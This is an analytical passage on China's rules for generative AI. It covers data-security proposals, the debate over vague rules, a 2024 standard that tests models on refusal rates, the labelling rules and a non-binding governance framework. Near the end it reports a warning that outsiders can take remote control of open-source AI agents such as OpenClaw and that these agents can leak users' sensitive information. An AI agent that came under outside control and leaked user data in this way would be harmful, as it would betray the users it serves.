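Liu and Lin (2023) focus on data security. They want regulators to sort large models by the risk they pose to data, assign responsibility for every stage of a model's operation, and experiment with more tolerant supervision. These proposals partly conflict with the other article's, because supplying more personal data for training also increases the amount that can leak.

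Defenders reply that the drafters were balancing development against security. Zhu Wei, a specialist in communication law, told China Daily (*Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front*) that China manages AI with a "tool kit" spread across many laws instead of a single AI statute. Zheng, an academic at another university, said this approach sets boundaries while leaving companies space to innovate. Yao Xu likewise describes the aim as seizing opportunities while guarding against risks (*Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, 2025).

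The changes made between April and July support this reply better than the statements do, because regulators who cared only about control would have kept the fines and the three-month deadline. The need for balance is a weaker answer to the complaint about vagueness. A company can accept that the state must weigh two goals and still want to know which sentences harm the nation's image. It also cannot easily learn all its duties when they are spread across many regulatory tools.

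### The rules since 2023

In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, which turned much of the Measures into tests. A provider prepares at least 2,000 questions, and people check a sample of the model's answers. At least 90% of the sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by having the model decline to discuss politics. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

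China's labelling rules became stricter on 1 September 2025. Generated text, sound, images and video need a visible or audible label, and files also need a hidden one in their metadata (descriptive information stored with the file). Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn their users. The rules forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata, so the rules will probably catch more careless users than determined propagandists.

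The committee has also published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework for companies and regulators. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024, 2.0 a year later and 3.0 in September 2026, according to Xie Hui's *中国AI威胁论* (2026), on the "China AI threat theory". Xie, a researcher at a foreign-policy institute in Beijing, presents the updates as proof that China takes the risks seriously. According to Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the document covers faults within models, training data, computing infrastructure and supply chains, as well as risks to people's thinking. It therefore addresses more of the concerns that Chinese scholars raised in 2023 than the Measures do.

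In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin warns that outsiders can take remote control of devices through open-source AI agents such as OpenClaw, and that these agents can leak users' sensitive information. The Measures were not written for this danger. They place duties on companies that offer a service to the public, which a person running a downloaded agent on a home computer does not do.
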